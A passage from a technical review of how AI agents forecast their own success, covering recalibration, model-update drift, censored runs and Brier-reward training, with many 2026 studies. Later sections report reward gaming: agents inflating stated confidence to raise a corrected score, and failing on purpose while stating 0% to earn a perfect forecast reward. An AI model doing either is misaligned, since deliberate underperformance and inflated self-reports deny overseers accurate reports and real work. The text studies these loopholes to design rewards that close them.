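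Corrections have to use the agents' own record, because a correction borrowed from human projects can change an estimate in the wrong direction. People need to add time to their estimates, but the agents tested by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mostly overestimated. Garikaparthi found that models' estimates before a task were four to seven times the actual duration, often because they predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. Suppose an agent forecasts 60 minutes for a job that takes 12, and its past forecasts were also five times the actual duration. Adding 50%, as one might for a building project, gives 90 minutes, while dividing by five gives the correct 12.

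Choosing a class of past runs means trading precision against relevance. A success rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points when estimated from 400 varied coding runs, but those runs may include a kind of job that nearly always fails. With ten runs of exactly the right kind, the standard error is 16 points. One way to use both is to treat the broad class as a light prior, as described above, and update it with the ten closest runs.

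### Showing a model its own failures

A model that can see its past results might correct its own forecasts without a separate program. Barkan and colleagues tested this in a simulated job as a software contractor. The model received nine offers, one at a time, to write a short Python function. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. After each accepted contract, the model learned the result and its total profit, and all of this stayed in view for the next offer.

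The researchers built the offers from 271 problems that every model in their original group could solve and 193 that none could. A series of nine contracts can have 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable problems, and they ran each sequence once, so half the contracts at each position were solvable. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would accept half and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

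The instructions told the model that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that it should be more judicious in future. Even so, every model's average forecast was above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed close to zero.

Other models changed their behaviour more than their stated confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. Profits rose greatly for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, mostly because they declined more offers, as their ability to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones had improved only slightly. A model that ranks offers moderately well by their chance of success can make money by refusing the bottom half. If 65% of the accepted half succeed, the average profit is 15 cents per offer,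 compared with zero for accepting everything.

The models' decisions were reasonable given their forecasts. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently when its forecast was above some threshold, and all were risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that inflated forecasts, rather than irrational choices, held profits down. An outside correction can fix this kind of error by lowering the forecasts without changing their order.

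The models had a short history of only nine offers, and they found out nothing about the contracts they declined. They also had to answer without reasoning first, since a reasoning model could have solved the problem before giving its forecast. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may learn faster. But a longer memory also has risks. In *FutureSim* (2026), where agents forecast world events over time, some treated lessons in their own notes as certain and then made overconfident mistakes.

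Correcting a model's reported numbers outside the model can also help other agents that rely on them. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) studied agents that exchange probabilities over several rounds. Miscalibrated reports lowered their performance, and recalibration recovered part of the loss. When the agents also leaned towards each other's views, a correction that took the previous message into account recovered nearly all of the loss.

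### How corrections fail

There appears to be no published account of an operator correcting the reports of agents in live use with a separate correction for each model. Companies may do this privately, but even the basic measurements are often missing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers often introduce new models without measuring whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy. What follows is therefore based on experiments and arithmetic, without published results from live use to confirm it.

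Applying the same correction to every run, such as subtracting 20 points, can't improve their ranking. With the formula from the first example, stopping every run with a corrected chance below 50% is the same as stopping every run with a stated chance below 95%. In tests on agents' runs, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) found that recalibration could greatly improve the accuracy of the probabilities while hardly changing measures of ranking. Using separate corrections for different groups of reports can change the order between groups. If two agents with the Opus bias both report 60%, one before starting and one at the 75% checkpoint, the corrected forecasts are 24% and 73%.

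**New types of task.** A correction can fail badly on types of task it was not trained on. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a more elaborate correction that uses 48 features of a run, such as how the probabilities of the model's words change from step to step. On the open-ended questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an ECE of 0.504, while a version trained on the exam itself had an ECE of 0.031. Both had an AUROC of about 0.64, so the version trained on MMLU-Pro ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well, but its confidence estimates were much further from the actual success rate.

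Corrections transferred much better between similar tasks. One trained on simple factual questions had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one trained on HotpotQA itself (0.082). On GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, a correction trained on seven other datasets together had an ECE of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained directly on GAIA, although direct training gave a better Brier score and ranking. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found with mathematical questions that transfer can work in only one direction, so a correction that carries over from research to repairs may not carry over the other way.

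A provider may change a model without changing its name. Suppose the old version succeeded in 40% of the runs where it reported 90%, but the new version succeeds in 70% of such runs. A correction based on the old version will still estimate their chance of success at 40%, so a harness that stops anything below 50% will stop all of them, even though most would have succeeded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends fixing the exact version where possible, and rerunning the same test items whenever the provider, version or settings change.

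For agents, the operator can do part of this check with little effort before any new run has finished, by showing saved checkpoints to the new version and comparing its reports with the old ones. The old version did the work, so the new version's reports aren't quite self-reports, but a large shift is still a clear warning. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple statistic for such comparisons, the share of requests on which two versions lead to different outcomes, such as answering or escalating to a human. Here it would be the share of checkpoints at which the harness would make a different decision.

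After an update, the operator needs new runs to detect any change in the success rate. With 100 tasks per version, the standard error of each success rate is about 5 percentage points, so only a large change will be detectable. Until enough results arrive, the operator can treat the updated version as a new model and use the old record as a weak prior.

When a run is stopped early, the record doesn't include whether it would have succeeded. Suppose agents report 80% at the halfway point in 200 runs, of which 100 would succeed. A monitor stops 60 of the runs, including 45 that would have failed. Of the other 140 runs, 85 succeed, so the recorded success rate is 61% instead of 50%. Counting every stopped run as a failure gives 43%, which is too low.

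Statistical methods for unfinished runs often assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the likely outcome. Raghu and colleagues point out that a fixed limit on steps can satisfy this assumption, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail violates it. The operator can correct for this by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and counting each result ten times. In the example, six of the 60 flagged runs would continue. Their weighted results would average 15 successes, which would bring the estimate back to 50%. With only six runs, any single estimate would be rough.

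**Rewarding the corrected score.** An agent trained to earn a high corrected score will learn to state higher numbers, because the corrected score rises with the stated one. In the first example, claiming 99% instead of 70% raises the corrected chance from 25% to 69% with no change in the work. A team that picks the prompt with the highest average corrected score will have the same problem, even without training. Refitting the correction afterwards makes the average accurate again, but if the agent now reports 99% on every run, no correction can use its reports to tell good runs from bad ones.

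## Training agents to forecast their own outcomes

Training can change an agent's own reports, which recalibration leaves as they are. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training program makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Hathidara adds a reward for the forecast an agent states at each step.

### A reward for stating the true probability

The labels for this reward cost nothing extra, because the training method already makes several attempts at each task. Hathidara's live agent made six. If two of the six succeed, every forecast in those two attempts gets the label Y = 1, and every forecast in the other four gets Y = 0. A forecast c, between 0 and 1, then earns

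reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

which is 1 minus the squared error used in the Brier score. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of success from its current position:

| Stated chance | Reward after a success | Reward after a failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.3 × 0.96 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.54 |

If the true chance is p and the agent forecasts c, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The forecast affects only the last term, so the average reward is highest when c = p. If the true chance is 0.3, forecasting 0.8 instead lowers the average reward by 0.5², or 0.25.

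Small changes to the formula can remove this property. With a reward of 1 − |c − Y|, the same agent would average 0.58 for stating 30% and 0.70 for stating 0%. Hathidara's live experiments also included a small bonus for spreading out the forecasts. In the simplest version, the bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which favours numbers near 50%. With this bonus, an agent with a 30% chance gets the highest average reward by stating about 36%, and one with a 5% chance by stating about 18%.

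### Forecasting the outcome or the current step

Other training methods reward predictions about the current step. *ANTE* (2026) trains a coding agent with 32 billion parameters to predict the results of its own actions. In one example, the agent correctly predicts that a check will fail and earns the full reward. This skill is useful, but a failing check may be a normal stage of a repair that later succeeds. An agent could also predict every step correctly in a run that is going to fail.

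Hathidara argues that the final outcome is the better target for long tasks, because many different routes can succeed and it is often unclear whether a single step is correct. But the outcome is a crude label. A sensible forecast of 80% at step 3 is scored against Y = 0 if the agent makes the run fail at step 25. Training needs many attempts for such accidents to average out.

### Better forecasts on recorded runs

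Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs from three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), and TextWorld (adventure games). The table gives the AUROC on new recordings.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
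| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with the effect of step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to belong to a successful run. But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained agent. Training still added some information, because the values in the last row are well above the untrained agent's under the same adjustment (0.479 to 0.534). The large gain on WebShop is less certain than the others because it is based on only 18 to 23 steps from successful runs.

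Some of the improvement came from the agent learning to give a readable number, because the software filled in 50% whenever it didn't. On the steps where the untrained agent did give a number, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld. Compared with those scores, the gains from training shrink to 0.07 and 0.10, respectively.

In ALFWorld, the untrained model's entropy already predicted success with an AUROC of 0.741, better than the model's confidence estimates after training, so an operator with access to its word probabilities might not have needed the training. Training also made entropy a worse predictor, lowering its AUROC from 0.667 to 0.399 in TextWorld and from 0.806 to 0.430 in WebShop. Both final values are below 0.5, which means the trained model tended to be more certain of its words on steps where it went on to fail.

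The form of the reward made little difference on WebShop. Six forms gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping intervals, while training without a reward for forecasts gave 0.56. One of the six, 1 − |c − Y|, rewards agents for exaggerating their forecasts. It could still do well because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, which exaggeration can preserve.

### A live agent that learns which tasks it will fail

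The recordings contain only one run per game, so they can't separate hard tasks from bad attempts. Hathidara therefore also trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld and tested it on 128 new tasks. He tried four variants of the Brier reward and a *format-only* control, which rewarded the agent for succeeding and for giving a readable number, whether or not the number was accurate.

| Measure | Untrained | Format-only | Four forecast rewards |
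|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053 to 0.115 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Success among the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 47% | 56% to 66% |

The control hardly changed, so the better forecasts came from the forecast reward. They did not cost the agent any clear loss of success.

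Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs, and much of the fall in ECE comes from the agent learning this base rate, as Hathidara notes. Training lowered the agent's mean confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A constant forecast equal to the base rate would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. In the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than a constant forecast. The spread bonus may explain some of the remaining error, since the agent with the simplest version averaged 16%, close to the 18% that the bonus favours when the true chance is 5%.

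Training helped the agent recognise difficult tasks sooner. In a separate check with random variation turned off, the untrained agent began all 64 tasks with a forecast of exactly 50%. Training raised the AUROC at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback from the environment, from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But this would not have helped an operator choose tasks after three steps. The half of the tasks with the highest early confidence had a success rate of 36% before training and 35% to 36% afterwards.

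Training didn't clearly improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its within-task AUROC for the first three steps was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 afterwards, depending on the version. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, all four trained versions did slightly worse than the untrained agent, though not significantly. One version beat the format-only control by 0.127, but that comparison covered only five tasks. None of the versions met the standard that Hathidara had set in advance.

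The training method probably explains this. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes down every forecast from the first step onwards. The agent learns about the task but not about the differences between attempts, which Gill and colleagues' monitor could often detect.

The TextWorld results were more hopeful but hard to interpret. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%, and its within-task AUROC for the first three steps improved by 0.07 on the tasks that allowed a comparison. But the trained agent's overall figure was still only 0.506, and a format-only agent did at least as well, so the gains can't be attributed to the forecast reward. In live WebShop runs, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded, too few to test within-task forecasts.

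A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from an AUROC of 0.697 to 0.729 in ALFWorld, but the 95% interval for the change includes zero (−0.016 to 0.073). Hathidara trained each live version only once. There appears to be no published test of this method on a model near the current frontier, so it's unclear whether stronger agents would learn more about their individual attempts.

### Training reports of progress and beliefs

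Besides prompting models for progress estimates, as described earlier, Ma, Zheng and colleagues train models to make them. After each run, the agent uses its knowledge of the result to estimate how far it had come at every step. Training then rewards estimates made during the run that agree with these hindsight estimates. On WebShop, this raised average success by 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with training that included progress estimates but not hindsight.

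The evidence that the progress reports became more accurate is much weaker. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimates were 31.6 points higher in successful runs than in failed ones, compared with 1.1 points for the comparison model. But the 31.6 comes from hindsight estimates, which the agent made after learning the result. The agent also writes both the live estimate and the target, so the two can agree even when both are wrong. Comparing the live estimates with a list of verified requirements would show whether they had become more accurate.

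*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains reports about the state of the world instead of forecasts. One model keeps a list of claims, including progress towards each subgoal, and labels each on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses actions using the list and the latest observation. In text adventure games, average success was 72.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 79.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 58.3% and 74.0% for agents trained to choose actions directly. Reducing the scale to "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered success by 4.5 and 14 points, so the finer grades of certainty seem to help the agent act.

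The labels were not well calibrated. Their Brier score improved from 0.40 to 0.28 during a run, which is still worse than the 0.25 that would come from giving every claim a 50% chance. Most of the error was underconfidence. Early in a run, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true. The scoring exaggerates the underconfidence because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, while the agent's instructions define it as having no evidence. One of the rewards also encouraged the model to use all the labels equally often, which could lead it to express unfounded doubts.

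### Whether forecasts stay honest when training rewards success

Rewarding success alone can make overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward only for correct answers, and its average confidence on a competition test rose from about 88% to above 98%. The effect may depend on the agent's tools. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that success-only training raised confidence in wrong answers from 90% to 95% for an agent that searched for information, but lowered it from 92% to 87% for one that ran code. They suggest the difference arises because code can fail visibly, whereas a search nearly always returns something.

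Rewarding only the forecast creates the opposite problem, because an agent can guarantee a perfect forecast by failing on purpose and stating 0%. Under the Brier reward, this earns 1.00, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance averages 0.79. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which combined rewards remove this incentive. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for success and loses k times the squared error of its forecast:

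| Reward | Honest attempt, 30% chance | Honest attempt, 5% chance | Fail on purpose, state 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only, k = 1 | −0.21 | −0.048 | 0 |
| Success and forecast, k = 1/3 | +0.23 | +0.034 | 0 |
| Success and forecast, k = 1 | +0.09 | +0.0025 | 0 |
| Success and forecast, k = 2 | −0.12 | −0.045 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues prove that when k is at most 1, an agent does best by trying its hardest and stating its true chance of success. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty leaves the loophole open. In their experiments on practical datasets, models sometimes exploited the unsafe rewards, while the safe rewards were resistant to exploitation.

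Even a reward that is safe in theory can give a weak incentive to try. At k = 1, an honest attempt earns only p² more than deliberate failure, which is almost nothing on a hard task. When Xuan and colleagues trained a search agent based on Qwen2.5-3B with this reward, its accuracy on one set of factual questions was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after success-only training. Its forecasts were far better, with an ECE of 0.09 against 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.60, so forecast metrics alone would have ranked it above the more accurate agent.

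Lowering k to 1/3 kept accuracy at 44.5%, with an ECE of 0.31. A reward that was always higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one did slightly better on both measures (45.5% and 0.30). The effect of k = 1 on accuracy varied by model and task. A 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate on the same questions, but its accuracy on a less familiar set fell from 40.7% to 24.4%.

Hathidara's live training also gave success and the forecast equal weight. Success in ALFWorld held steady at about 20%. Because it didn't rise, the experiment can't show whether an agent keeps forecasting honestly as it becomes much more capable.

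Another solution is to keep the two rewards apart. Ma, Wen and colleagues let the reward for success adjust only the words of the answer, and the reward for calibration adjust only the words that state the confidence. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 40.0% | 0.515 |
| One combined reward | 32.8% | 0.224 |
| Separate rewards | 41.6% | 0.188 |

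The combined reward was less harmful overall than this test suggests. It lowered accuracy on two of five mathematics benchmarks but raised it on the other three, and average accuracy was 56.5% with it and 57.4% without it. These benchmarks also tested single answers. In a longer task, an agent that can see its earlier forecasts may act on them, so training the forecast's words separately from the rest would not fully separate their effects.

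Developers can also use a separate model to predict success. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) does this to assign credit to individual actions. An action that raises the predicted chance of success from 40% to 60% gets a credit of 0.2, and one that lowers it gets negative credit. Using the agent's own forecast for this would be unsafe for the same reason that rewarding a corrected score is unsafe.
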